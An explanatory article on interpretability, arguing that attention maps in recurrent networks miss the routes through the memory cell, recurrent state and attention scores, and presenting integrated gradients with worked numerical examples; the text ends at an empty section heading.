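# Why attention weights are a weak explanation of model decisions: the routes from input to output that they leave out

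## How attention maps came to be read as explanations, 2014 to 2016

Attention is an operation in a neural network that takes a weighted sum of vectors (lists of numbers). Each vector belongs to one position of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a region of a photograph. For each position, the network computes a non-negative attention weight, which sets how much that position's vector counts in the sum. The weights in each sum add up to 1. Since every word gets one weight, a researcher can print the sentence with the heavily weighted words shaded. The resulting heat map, or attention map, looks much like an explanation of the network's output.

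Researchers have disagreed about whether an attention map explains a model's decision since 2017, when Sundararajan, Taly and Yan objected that attention is only one of several routes by which a word can influence the output. A route is a chain of operations inside the network that leads from an input word to the output. People began reading attention maps as explanations when working with recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Transformers, which apply attention in every layer, have since replaced most of those models, but the argument started with recurrent networks and is easier to follow in them.

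### Word vectors, recurrent state and memory cell

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a word vector, usually a list of fifty to a few hundred numbers. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Attention-Based Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Relation Classification*, write this step as a product, e_i = W v_i. Here v_i has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication picks out the word's column of W. Training sets the numbers in that column. No single number has an agreed meaning, so an explanation in terms of words has to reduce each word's many numbers to one score.

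A recurrent network takes the word vectors in order and updates a second vector, the recurrent state, at each word. In the simplest version the new state is

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1))

where x_t is the current word vector, h_(t−1) is the state after the previous word, W and U are matrices that training sets, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last word the state depends, in principle, on every word in the text. In practice recent words dominate, because each step multiplies and squeezes whatever remains of the earlier ones.

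The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with this by adding another vector, the memory cell c_t. Two of the papers that made attention maps popular, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, and Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), *Show, Attend and Tell*, both use the same update:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

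h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The multiplications are entry by entry. The network computes g_t, the candidate new content, from the current word and the previous recurrent state. The other three vectors are gates, with entries between 0 and 1, and in the basic design they depend on the same two inputs. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell appears in the recurrent state.

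The first equation is a sum, which makes long storage possible. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 for some entry of the cell, about 61% of the old value remains after fifty words (0.99 to the fiftieth power). At 0.5, about a thousandth remains after ten words. While the output gate is near 0, content can also stay in the cell without appearing in the recurrent state, then emerge many words later.

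Many models run two recurrent networks over the same text, one from each end, and join their states at each position. When both networks are LSTMs, the pair is called a bidirectional LSTM. It serves as an encoder, the part of a network that turns the input words into the vectors that attention weighs. Its vector at the fifth word represents that word only loosely, since it also carries traces of all the words before and after.

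### Additive attention in a translation model

Early neural translation systems squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and generated the translation from that. Quality fell off badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one encoder vector h_j for every source word instead, and had the network build a fresh mixture of them for each word of the translation. (Their recurrent units were a relative of the LSTM with gates but no separate memory cell.)

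Suppose the network is about to produce French word number i, and its own recurrent state on the French side is s_(i−1). It first gives each English position j a score:

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_(i−1) + U h_j)

The name "additive attention" comes from the sum inside the tanh, which combines the French state with the English vector. The vector v and the matrices W and U come out of training along with the rest of the network. Next, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

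α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

Three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then computes the context vector z_i as the weighted sum Σ_j α_ij h_j. It computes the next French state from z_i, the old state and the previous French word. It then computes the next French word from z_i, the new state and the same previous word.

For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention produced a large gain in English-to-French translation, raising the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human reference translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The bright squares, which marked large weights, mostly ran down the diagonal but left it where French word order differs. For "European Economic Area", the strongest weight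 for "zone" fell on "Area", and the strongest weights for the next French words fell on "Economic" and then "European". The researchers wrote that such grids show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

Translation suits this reading because a bilingual reader knows that "zone" translates "Area" and can check the grid against that knowledge. But this only tests whether the weights match human word alignment, not how much each English word influenced the French one. Bahdanau and colleagues describe each h_j as containing information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around word j.

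### The same mechanism in a text classifier

A text classifier outputs one label, so there are no output words to align with the input. The design that later became the standard test case, described in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), puts a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM. The encoder produces a vector h_t for each word, the attention layer scores these vectors and applies softmax to get weights α_t, and the network computes the weighted sum r = Σ_t α_t h_t. A last layer computes the prediction from r alone. The scoring formula is the one used in translation, except that a classifier has no decoder state to compare with the word vectors, so a trained vector replaces it or the term is dropped.

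Zhou and colleagues used this design to label the relation between two nouns. In "Flowers are carried into the chapel", for example, the right label for flowers and chapel is Entity-Destination. Their model's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 84.0, against 82.7 for a bidirectional LSTM with the same word vectors and no attention. They wrote that the model could "automatically focus on the words that have decisive effect on classification". The experiments reported only F1 scores, which are good evidence that attention helped but don't show which words were decisive.

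A film review printed by Jain and Wallace shows how natural it is to read an attention map as an explanation. The reviewer complains of having sat through the film and exclaims "what a waste of time". The network outputs 0.01, which is firmly negative, and its attention map highlights "waste". Almost anyone would conclude that the network classified the review as negative because of that word. But the attention weight multiplies the encoder's vector at the position of "waste", which also holds whatever the two LSTMs carried there from the rest of the review. The classifier's last layer receives only the weighted sum of these vectors, but a word can affect that sum through another word's vector.

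### From alignment to reasons

Attention maps had their widest appeal in image captioning. Xu and colleagues represented each picture as a 14-by-14 grid of 196 region vectors, and an LSTM wrote the caption using a new set of 196 weights for every word. To display the weights, they enlarged the grid sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photograph. They wrote that this added "an extra layer of interpretability". They also published maps for wrong captions, such as "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", to give an intuition for why the mistakes happened. Using the maps this way makes a claim about what caused the mistakes, and the main support for that claim was that people agreed with the maps. The architecture gave some reason to doubt it, because the average of all 196 region vectors sets the LSTM's initial recurrent state and memory cell. Every region therefore feeds into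 the caption, whatever weight it receives later.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) made the claim explicit for text classification in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. Their model weighted the words within each sentence and then the sentences within each document. They wrote that attention provides "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". They showed attention maps for hand-picked examples, including a Yelp restaurant review, and also examined the weights on individual words across the test reviews. The weight on "good" clustered near zero in one-star reviews and increased with the rating, while the weight on "bad" showed the opposite pattern.

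So the weights did track something relevant, but the same paper found that the network lost little accuracy without them. When Yang and colleagues trained it with a plain average in place of the learned weights, accuracy was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points lower across six datasets. The network with attention may still have relied on its weights, but a recurrent encoder can reach most of that accuracy with no weighting, which weakens the case that the weights account for the decision.

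In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) predicted heart failure from records of patients' past visits, using 3,884 cases and 28,903 controls. They identified the visits that contributed to a prediction by looking for the largest attention weights, a step they called straightforward. Unusually, they also labeled the recurrence under a standard attention layer as something that "hinders interpretation of the model". In their design, each visit's vector is a simple linear function of its medical codes. Two recurrent networks, running from the latest visit backwards, produce only the weights, which are a number α_j for each visit and a vector β_j that rescales the entries of the visit's vector.

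Because the rest is linear, the score behind the prediction splits exactly into one term per medical code, plus a constant. For code k at visit j, with x_jk recording whether the code is present, the term is

α_j W(β_j × E_k) x_jk

where E_k is the code's vector and W the final layer. For one patient from the test set, old skin complaints came out with tiny terms and recent heart diagnoses with large ones. The design cost nothing in accuracy: the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks future patients above controls, was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network. This is a far better grounded explanation than a bare heat map. It still has a gap, because the formula holds α and β fixed although the recurrent networks compute them from the same visits. A diagnosis that matters by changing the weight of another visit gets no credit for it.

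Rocktäschel and colleagues put the warning most plainly. Their task was entailment: given a premise and a hypothesis, decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One LSTM processed the premise, and a second, which started from the first one's final memory cell, processed the hypothesis. Attention then weighed the premise vectors into a sum r, and the classifier worked from

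h* = tanh(W_p r + W_x h_N)

where h_N is the last recurrent state of the second LSTM. Their maps look convincing. In one, the weight goes to "pink", the colour of the coat in the premise, which clashes with "blue" in the hypothesis, and passes over "yellow", the colour of a toy. Yet they advised care in interpreting any of this, since "the model is not forced to solely rely on representations obtained from attention", and pointed to the term h_N. When the two sentences had nothing to do with each other, the weights drifted to function words, and they suspected that h_N was then doing most of the work.

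In the model without attention, the memory cell was the only link from premise to hypothesis, and the model got 80.9% right. Attention at the last word of the hypothesis raised this to 82.3%, and attention at every word raised it to 83.5%. These networks were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show what the ones with attention relied on, but the cell could evidently carry a great deal of information from the premise.

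*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization. Without that limit, the phrase became a standard quotation for the broader view that attention explains models, and Jain and Wallace later used it to summarize the common view in the field. They also remarked that translation researchers seldom stressed interpretability. The claim had therefore taken hold mainly in classification, a kind of task that the original wording left out.

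### What the maps were supposed to deliver

Readers wanted the maps to provide an attribution, which is a score for how much each input feature contributes to a particular output. Two simple attribution measures already existed, and both appear in most of the later experiments.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributes. For example, if a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2, the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, but a contributes only 0.3 to the output and b contributes 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives those contributions here because the model is linear. Nonlinear networks require more care.

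The other measure, leave-one-out, is the change in the network's output when one word is deleted. Measuring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs. Li and colleagues applied it to film reviews and found that some deletions improved the prediction. Their bidirectional LSTM did better on the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" when "skip" was deleted. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map could have highlighted "skip" but could not have shown that the word made the prediction worse. Leave-one-out can also miss a word's influence. If a review contains two strongly negative words and either is enough for a negative prediction, deleting one may change nothing.

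Any such score can be good in two separate ways. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) gives the distinction that the field settled on. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A network that had picked up an irrelevant quirk of its training data would have a faithful explanation that looked absurd. The shaded "waste", the coat and the European Economic Area are all highly plausible. Bastings and Filippova argue that faithfulness is what counts for a developer who wants to find out what a model is doing. In 2019, four years after the captioning maps appeared, Jain and Wallace wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally evaluated whether heavily weighted words were responsible for a model's output.

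## The 2017 argument: attention leaves out the memory cell and the recurrent state

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had given the main reason to doubt that assumption two years earlier, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They pointed out that in an LSTM with attention, a word can influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state as well as through attention. The attention weights alone therefore show only part of what each word contributed.

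Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made the argument in a few sentences of their related-work section and did no experiment to test how much it mattered in practice. Their paper is mainly about integrated gradients, an attribution method whose scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for an uninformative one. They tried the method on an LSTM translation system but didn't compare the results with attention weights. They also had some stake in the objection, because they were proposing a rival to attention maps.

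A few months earlier, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) had presented the same method without mentioning attention among the alternatives. One of its examples still helps to illustrate the objection. It uses an LSTM language model, which predicts the next word of a text, without attention. In a text about a halt in the trading of "ual" (an airline company), the model had to predict a second "ual" seven words after the first. Integrated gradients attributed about two thirds of the probability that the model assigned to the second "ual" to the first one. Without attention, that influence could travel only through the recurrent state and the memory cell. The probability was tiny, 0.0062, and this is a single sentence, so it shows only that these routes can carry a word's influence over some distance.

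### Two words and one recurrent step

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far an attention map can go astray. Each word is a single number, and so is each encoder vector:

h_1 = x_1

h_2 = x_2 + 0.9 h_1

output = 0.1 h_1 + 0.9 h_2

The recurrent term 0.9 h_1 carries the first word forward to the second position. The attention weights are fixed at 0.1 and 0.9. If x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0.2, then h_1 = 1, h_2 = 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and the output is 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09.

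An attention map of this network puts 90% of the weight on word 2. Substituting the first two equations into the third shows what each word supplied:

output = 0.1 x_1 + 0.9 (x_2 + 0.9 x_1) = 0.91 x_1 + 0.9 x_2

Word 1 contributes 0.91 to the output and word 2 contributes 0.18, so word 1 accounts for 83% of the output, although its weight is only 10%. Of word 1's 0.91, only 0.10 goes through its own position. The other 0.81 goes through the recurrent state into h_2, so it appears under word 2 in the map. Setting each word to zero in turn gives the same contributions, since the output falls to 0.18 without word 1 but only to 0.91 without word 2.

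The weights describe the weighted sum fairly accurately, since position 2 supplies 0.99 of the 1.09. The mistake comes from printing position 2's weight over word 2, when most of h_2 came from word 1.

### The routes inside a text classifier

The same thing can happen in a real classifier, where the vectors have hundreds of entries and a word can affect the output through more routes. In the most direct route, the word's own vector feeds into the encoder's vector at that position, which the attention layer then multiplies by an attention weight. An attention map is supposed to show this route, but it is only partly informative because the weight sets how much the encoder's vector counts, and the output also depends on what that vector contains.

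The recurrent state and the memory cell also carry traces of the word into the encoder's vectors at other positions. In addition, the recurrent state helps to set the gates. The forget gate, for example, is

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and b_f is a vector of constants that training sets. Because of the term U_f h_(t−1), a word such as "not" could change how much older content the cell keeps. Its influence would then show up in how strongly other words register, and its own position might get hardly any weight.

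Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, provide some evidence that these traces are substantial. They measured how closely each encoder vector aligns with the average of all the vectors in its text, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Across their datasets, the average for LSTM encoders ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On film reviews it was 0.69, against 0.08 for vectors with random directions, and on hospital records of diabetes patients it was 0.61, against 0.02. We would expect this similarity if every vector held something like a summary of the text, but the vectors could also be alike because they all shared a large constant part unrelated to the words.

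Such summaries might explain why punctuation marks in Yelp reviews received 28.6% of the attention weight but made up 11.0% of the tokens (words and marks). Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the vectors at those positions capture more about the surrounding text than about the marks themselves.

A word can also affect the output by changing the attention weights. The attention layer computes each score from an encoder vector, so anything that alters the vector can alter the score. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others. Suppose two words have equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the first word's vector would add 1 to the output at full weight and the second word's would add 0, the output is 0.5, and the second word appears to contribute nothing. But deleting the second word raises the first word's weight to 1, which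 doubles the output.

In question answering, the question can be limited to influencing the answer through the attention scores. Mohankumar and colleagues' model computes a score for each word of a passage from that word's encoder vector and the last recurrent state of the question. It then computes the answer from the weighted sum of the passage vectors alone. In one of their examples, the passage states that Sandra and Daniel each went to the garden, and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The attention map covers only the passage, so the words of the question have no weights, whatever their influence on the answer.

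Jain and Wallace deliberately left this route out when they compared attention weights with gradients in 2019. They held the weights fixed when computing the gradients, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word when its attention weight stays at the value shown in the heat map. Their leave-one-out scores do include the route, since the network recomputes the weights after each deletion.

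### Further routes in translation

A translation model has another recurrent network, the decoder, which produces the output words. It adds routes that don't go through the current attention weights. In the system that Bahdanau and colleagues built, the decoder's starting state is

s_0 = tanh(W_s b_1)

where b_1 is the state of the backward encoder at the first source word. The backward encoder gets to that word last, so b_1 depends on the whole source sentence. The decoder therefore has some information about every source word before it has computed a single attention weight.

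From then on, it keeps part of its state from one output word to the next:

s_i = (1 − u_i) × s_(i−1) + u_i × s̃_i

Here s̃_i is a candidate state that depends on the current context vector, and the gate u_i sets how much of the candidate to use. If u_i stays at 0.3 for some entry, 70% of the old value remains after one step and about a third after three. So what the decoder took from "Area" when it produced "zone" may still affect its choice of "économique", but the grid's row for "économique" shows only the weights from that step. The decoder also uses the previous target word, which itself depended on the source sentence.

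Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, raised much the same complaint that summer and supported it with cases. They trained a system of this design on 1.25 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences and traced influence through it with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes a number inside the network and divides it among the inputs that produced it, layer by layer, until each source word and each target word produced so far has a relevance score.

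In one error, the system translated a sentence about transatlantic relations as "a key topic of the meeting is to forge ahead". When it produced "forge", attention was strongest on the Chinese word for "transatlantic", which looks sensible but doesn't explain the mistake. The relevance scores were spread over several source words and earlier target words. In another error, the system left out one of the two houses of Pakistan's parliament. When the translation stopped, the missing word had a large attention weight, but the relevance scores were highest for the end-of-sentence marker and "senate", the word the system had just produced.

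A third case supports the complaint less, because attention and relevance agreed. Both singled out the Chinese negation as the most important word, but the system dropped the "not" and reversed the sentence's meaning. Ding and colleagues suggest that the preceding English words, "will talk", may have determined what came next. Their relevance scores are also an imperfect reference, because they depend on rules the researchers chose. For instance, when the network multiplies two numbers, each gets credit in proportion to its size. The paper doesn't count how often attention and relevance disagree, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how common it is.

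### Incomplete or wrong

The weak form of the objection is that attention maps leave out some of the routes by which words influence the output. The strong form is that the words the maps highlight are not the ones that mattered most.

The weak form of the argument needs no experiment because it follows from the equations of any network in which a recurrent encoder mixes information from different words before attention is applied. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued only for this form in 2017. Bastings and Filippova later made the same argument clearly, writing that attention weights reflect one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other inputs, while attribution methods typically cover the whole computation from the word vectors to the output.

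Jain and Wallace went further, calling it "misleading" to explain a prediction by highlighting the words with large weights. They suspected the same cause, that the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words. But this mixing alone doesn't prove that attention maps are misleading. Whether a map is wrong or only incomplete depends on how much of the input's influence on the prediction travels through routes the weights leave out.

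The two-word network shows the difference. If both inputs are 1 and we replace the 0.9 in the recurrent step with a number r, word 1 contributes 0.1 + 0.9r to the output and word 2 contributes 0.9. At r = 0.5, word 2 contributes 62% of the output, so the map's 90% is too high, but the map still ranks the words correctly. When r is above about 0.89, word 1 contributes more than word 2, and the map ranks them in the wrong order. In a real network, training determines how strong the recurrent step is, so only measurements on trained networks can support the strong form.

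A defender of attention maps could also read them as highlighting a neighborhood of words instead of a single word. If the vector at "waste" mostly reflects "waste" and the words beside it, a large weight there still points to the right part of the review. Ding and colleagues found some support for this in their translation system. In the forward encoder's state at the Chinese word for "years", the word just before it had more relevance than the one before that, and in the backward encoder relevance generally declined with distance. At punctuation marks, relevance was usually even more concentrated on the mark itself. This fits poorly with Mohankumar and colleagues' explanation for the weight on punctuation, although the two groups studied different tasks.

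### When the map is accurate

In the original example, the attention map differs from the contributions because the recurrent step mixes the words and the first input is five times as large as the second. Removing these two factors one at a time shows the effect of each. The attention map gives 10% to word 1 and 90% to word 2 in every row.

| Recurrent step | x_1 and x_2 | Output | Supplied by word 1 | Supplied by word 2 |
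|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 h_1 | 1 and 0.2 | 1.09 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.9 h_1 | 1 and 1 | 1.81 | 50% | 50% |
| None | 1 and 0.2 | 0.28 | 36% | 64% |
| None | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 10% | 90% |

The attention map matches the words' contributions only when nothing mixes the words and the weighted numbers are equal. Removing the recurrent step meets only the first condition, so word 1 still supplies 36% when its input is larger. In a classifier with real vectors, the second condition means that the final layer would give every encoder vector the same score if it received that vector alone. The comparison also holds the attention weights fixed. If they depend on the words, a neutral word can halve the output by taking weight from another word, as in the softmax example, even without recurrence.

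In the last row, where h_1 and h_2 are both 1, swapping the weights leaves the output at 1, as does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. The map correctly divides the output between the words, but the choice of weights doesn't affect the result. Mohankumar and colleagues raise this problem for LSTMs: if the encoder's vectors are nearly alike, very different weights produce nearly the same weighted sum, so we can't reliably say that a large weight led to the prediction.

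The real classifiers that encode each word separately come closest to meeting the conditions for an accurate map. In Jain and Wallace's tests, attention weights agreed much better with gradients in such models than in models with a recurrent encoder.

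## Integrated gradients and why it counts every route, 2017 to 2018

To credit a word for all its effects in a network, a method has to follow the word's influence from its vector to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients for this purpose in the same 2017 paper that raised the objection to attention maps. The method compares the input with a baseline, an uninformative input such as a text whose word vectors are all zero. It then divides the difference between the two outputs among the input words.

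### Computing the scores

Let F(x) be the network's output for the input x, for example the probability that a review is negative, and let x' be the baseline. The score of input number i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0, which gives the baseline, to 1, which gives the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the straight path between the two. In practice, a computer approximates it as follows:

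1. Choose the baseline x'.
2. Make m inputs, evenly spaced along the path and ending at the actual input. With an all-zero baseline and m = 4, these are the original word vectors multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. Run the network on each of these inputs and compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input number.
4. Average the m gradients for each input number.
5. Multiply each average by x_i − x'_i, the amount by which that number differs from the baseline.
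6. Add up the scores of all the numbers in a word's vector, which gives one score for the word.

The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so the method needs no changes to the network. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of steps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total of the scores within 5% of its correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. The number varies just as much in recent studies. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 steps for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

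Most of the inputs along the path are artificial. For example, the vector for "waste" multiplied by one half isn't the vector of any word and didn't occur in training. Later objections to the method stem partly from this, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) attributes the method's poor performance on large language models to such inputs.

### Why the scores add up

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x'), the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline. If the path is divided into very small steps, every input number changes a little at each step, and the output changes by the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its gradient. Adding up these products for all the input numbers and steps gives F(x) − F(x'). Each input number's score is the sum of its own products over all the steps, so the scores have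 the same total.

In symbols, let g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')). The chain rule gives

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

with the gradients taken at the point α on the path. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. The proof requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of ordinary networks.

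If the output for the baseline is close to zero, the scores divide up the output itself. Completeness also lets researchers check the calculation by comparing the total of the scores with the difference between the two outputs. If they don't match, researchers can use more steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies the method to Earth-system models, measures this gap as a percentage for increasing numbers of steps. But even when the total is correct, the individual words' shares may be wrong.

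### The path and the routes

The path in integrated gradients is a line of inputs from the baseline to the actual text, not a route through the network. The whole network runs at each point on that line, including its attention layer, recurrent state and memory cell, so the gradient there includes the contribution of every route from input to output.

Each operation in a network has a derivative, which measures how much its result changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. Multiplying the derivatives along a route gives the influence along that route, and the gradient is the sum of these products over all routes from the input to the output. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) state this form of the chain rule in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, where they call routes "paths", and it goes back to a 1974 paper by Friedrich Bauer.

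The two-word network from the previous section has two routes for word 1. It computes h_1 = x_1, then h_2 = x_2 + 0.9 h_1, and then the output 0.1 h_1 + 0.9 h_2:

- through its own position, from x_1 to h_1 to the output: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- through the recurrent step, from x_1 to h_1 to h_2 to the output: 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The sum is 0.91, the same figure that substituting the equations gave earlier.

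The same rule applies to the memory cell of an LSTM, where the product along the cell contains one forget gate for each word. The gradient also includes the routes through which earlier words affect those gates.

A deep network has too many routes to list, since their number usually grows exponentially with depth. Du and colleagues mention that Lu and colleagues computed the influence along 40,000 routes in an LSTM with only two layers. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, doesn't need to list the routes, because it works backward from the output and reuses earlier results. In the two-word network, it first finds that the derivative of the output with respect to h_2 is 0.9. The derivative with respect to h_1 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, which already combines both routes. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of connections between operations.

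A plain gradient of the whole network therefore counts every route, even without integration. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed in their gradient calculations, so they left out the routes through the attention scores.

The gradient is a sum over routes, so it also doesn't show which route carried the influence. The 0.91 could come from a strong recurrent step or from a large attention weight with no recurrence. If one route raises the output by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the total is zero, even though the word affects the output through both. Integrated gradients scores have the same limit. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) used the chain rule to divide these scores among the units of a hidden layer, and later work on LSTMs split a word's influence by route.

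### Flat regions

Integration deals with a different weakness of plain gradients: the response to tiny changes around the actual input can be zero even when the input was decisive. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1. Only x could have caused this change, but the gradient at 2 is 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input.

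Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole interval from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned this into an axiom, a requirement they thought every attribution method should meet. Under their sensitivity axiom, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom, but any method with completeness satisfies it because the one feature that differs must receive the whole difference in output.

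Real networks have flat regions too. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues gradually scaled up the word vectors of the first ten words in each of 20 passages, starting from zero, and tracked the probability that an LSTM language model gave to the next word. In all but one passage, the probability started near zero, fluctuated in the middle and was flat by the time the vectors reached full size.

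In one of their examples, the model read "the shareholders claimed more" and gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 as the next word. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009, which suggests that the word hardly mattered and, if anything, made "than" less likely. Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.6609, and the scores of all four words added up to 0.5322, close to the model's probability. The integrated gradients result fits English grammar better, but this is a single example chosen by the method's inventors.

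Integration doesn't always make much difference. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared three ways of measuring how much one step in a language model's reasoning influences another: the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients. The results were similar, though integrated gradients did slightly better and took much more computation. But this version used only five points along the path, so it may have been a rough approximation.

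### When one word sets another word's weight

The simplest model of the route through another word's attention weight is a product:

F = x_1 × x_2

Word 1 sets the attention weight x_1, which multiplies the content x_2 from word 2. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are both 1, with a baseline of 0 for each. The output is then 1, compared with 0 at the baseline.

The gradient with respect to x_1 is x_2, which equals α on the path, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages one half. The same holds for x_2, so integrated gradients gives each word a score of 0.5. An attention map would show the weight over word 2 and assign nothing to word 1.

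| Measure | Word 1 | Word 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention map | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out (word set to 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Gradient times input and leave-one-out both give word 1 a nonzero score, but their totals are twice the actual output because each word gets full credit for a result that needed both. The integrated gradients approximation becomes more accurate with more steps. With 20 steps, it gives each word 0.525, so the total is 5% too high. With 100 steps, the total is 1% too high.

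It is hard to dispute that word 1 deserves some credit, because the output would be 0 without it. The equal split is more of a convention. It comes from the straight path, on which both inputs grow together. If the path raised x_1 to 1 before raising x_2, word 2 would get all the credit, and in the reverse order word 1 would get it all. The total would be 1 either way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended the straight path by arguing that it treats interchangeable inputs alike, but later critics didn't find this decisive.

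Some researchers prefer an unequal split. An LSTM contains many such products, in which a gate multiplies a signal. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes a rule for layer-wise relevance propagation that gives the signal all the credit and the gate none. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) defends the rule by arguing that gates were designed to control the flow of information and are not information themselves. The same reasoning would justify an attention map that credits only word 2. This view is sensible for finding where the content came from, but less useful for finding what would have changed the answer, since a word that works through a gate may get no credit for reversing it.

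Products also cause problems for DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for the baseline and passes the differences back through the network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that DeepLIFT often approximates integrated gradients well, but that it loses completeness when a network multiplies two signals and gives no meaningful results for recurrent networks with gates.

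### Networks that compute the same function

The second axiom in the 2017 paper, implementation invariance, requires two networks to get the same attributions if they produce the same output for every input. Integrated gradients satisfies it because a gradient depends only on how the output varies with the input, regardless of how the network computes that output.

Two networks that compute the same function can have different attention maps, but integrated gradients gives them the same scores. The two-word network computes 0.91 x_1 + 0.9 x_2, with attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Another network could compute exactly the same function without a recurrent step, by giving the two words weights of about 0.503 and 0.497 and multiplying the weighted sum by 1.81. For the inputs 1 and 0.2, integrated gradients scores the words 0.91 and 0.18 in both networks, while the attention map changes from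 10% and 90% to roughly half each.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT also fail this test. The counterexample in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses two small networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The two networks always produce the same output. For the inputs 3 and 1, both output 1, and integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The other two methods give different scores for each network.

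This requirement may not suit every explanation. A developer who asks which words the output depends on has good reason to want it, because networks that compute the same function depend on their inputs in the same way. But someone who asks how the network arrived at its answer is asking about the implementation. The two-word networks work differently, since one of them passes word 1 to the second position, yet integrated gradients gives the same result for both. Attention weights describe part of that internal process, but they don't show how the content got to each position.

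### Alignments from a translation system

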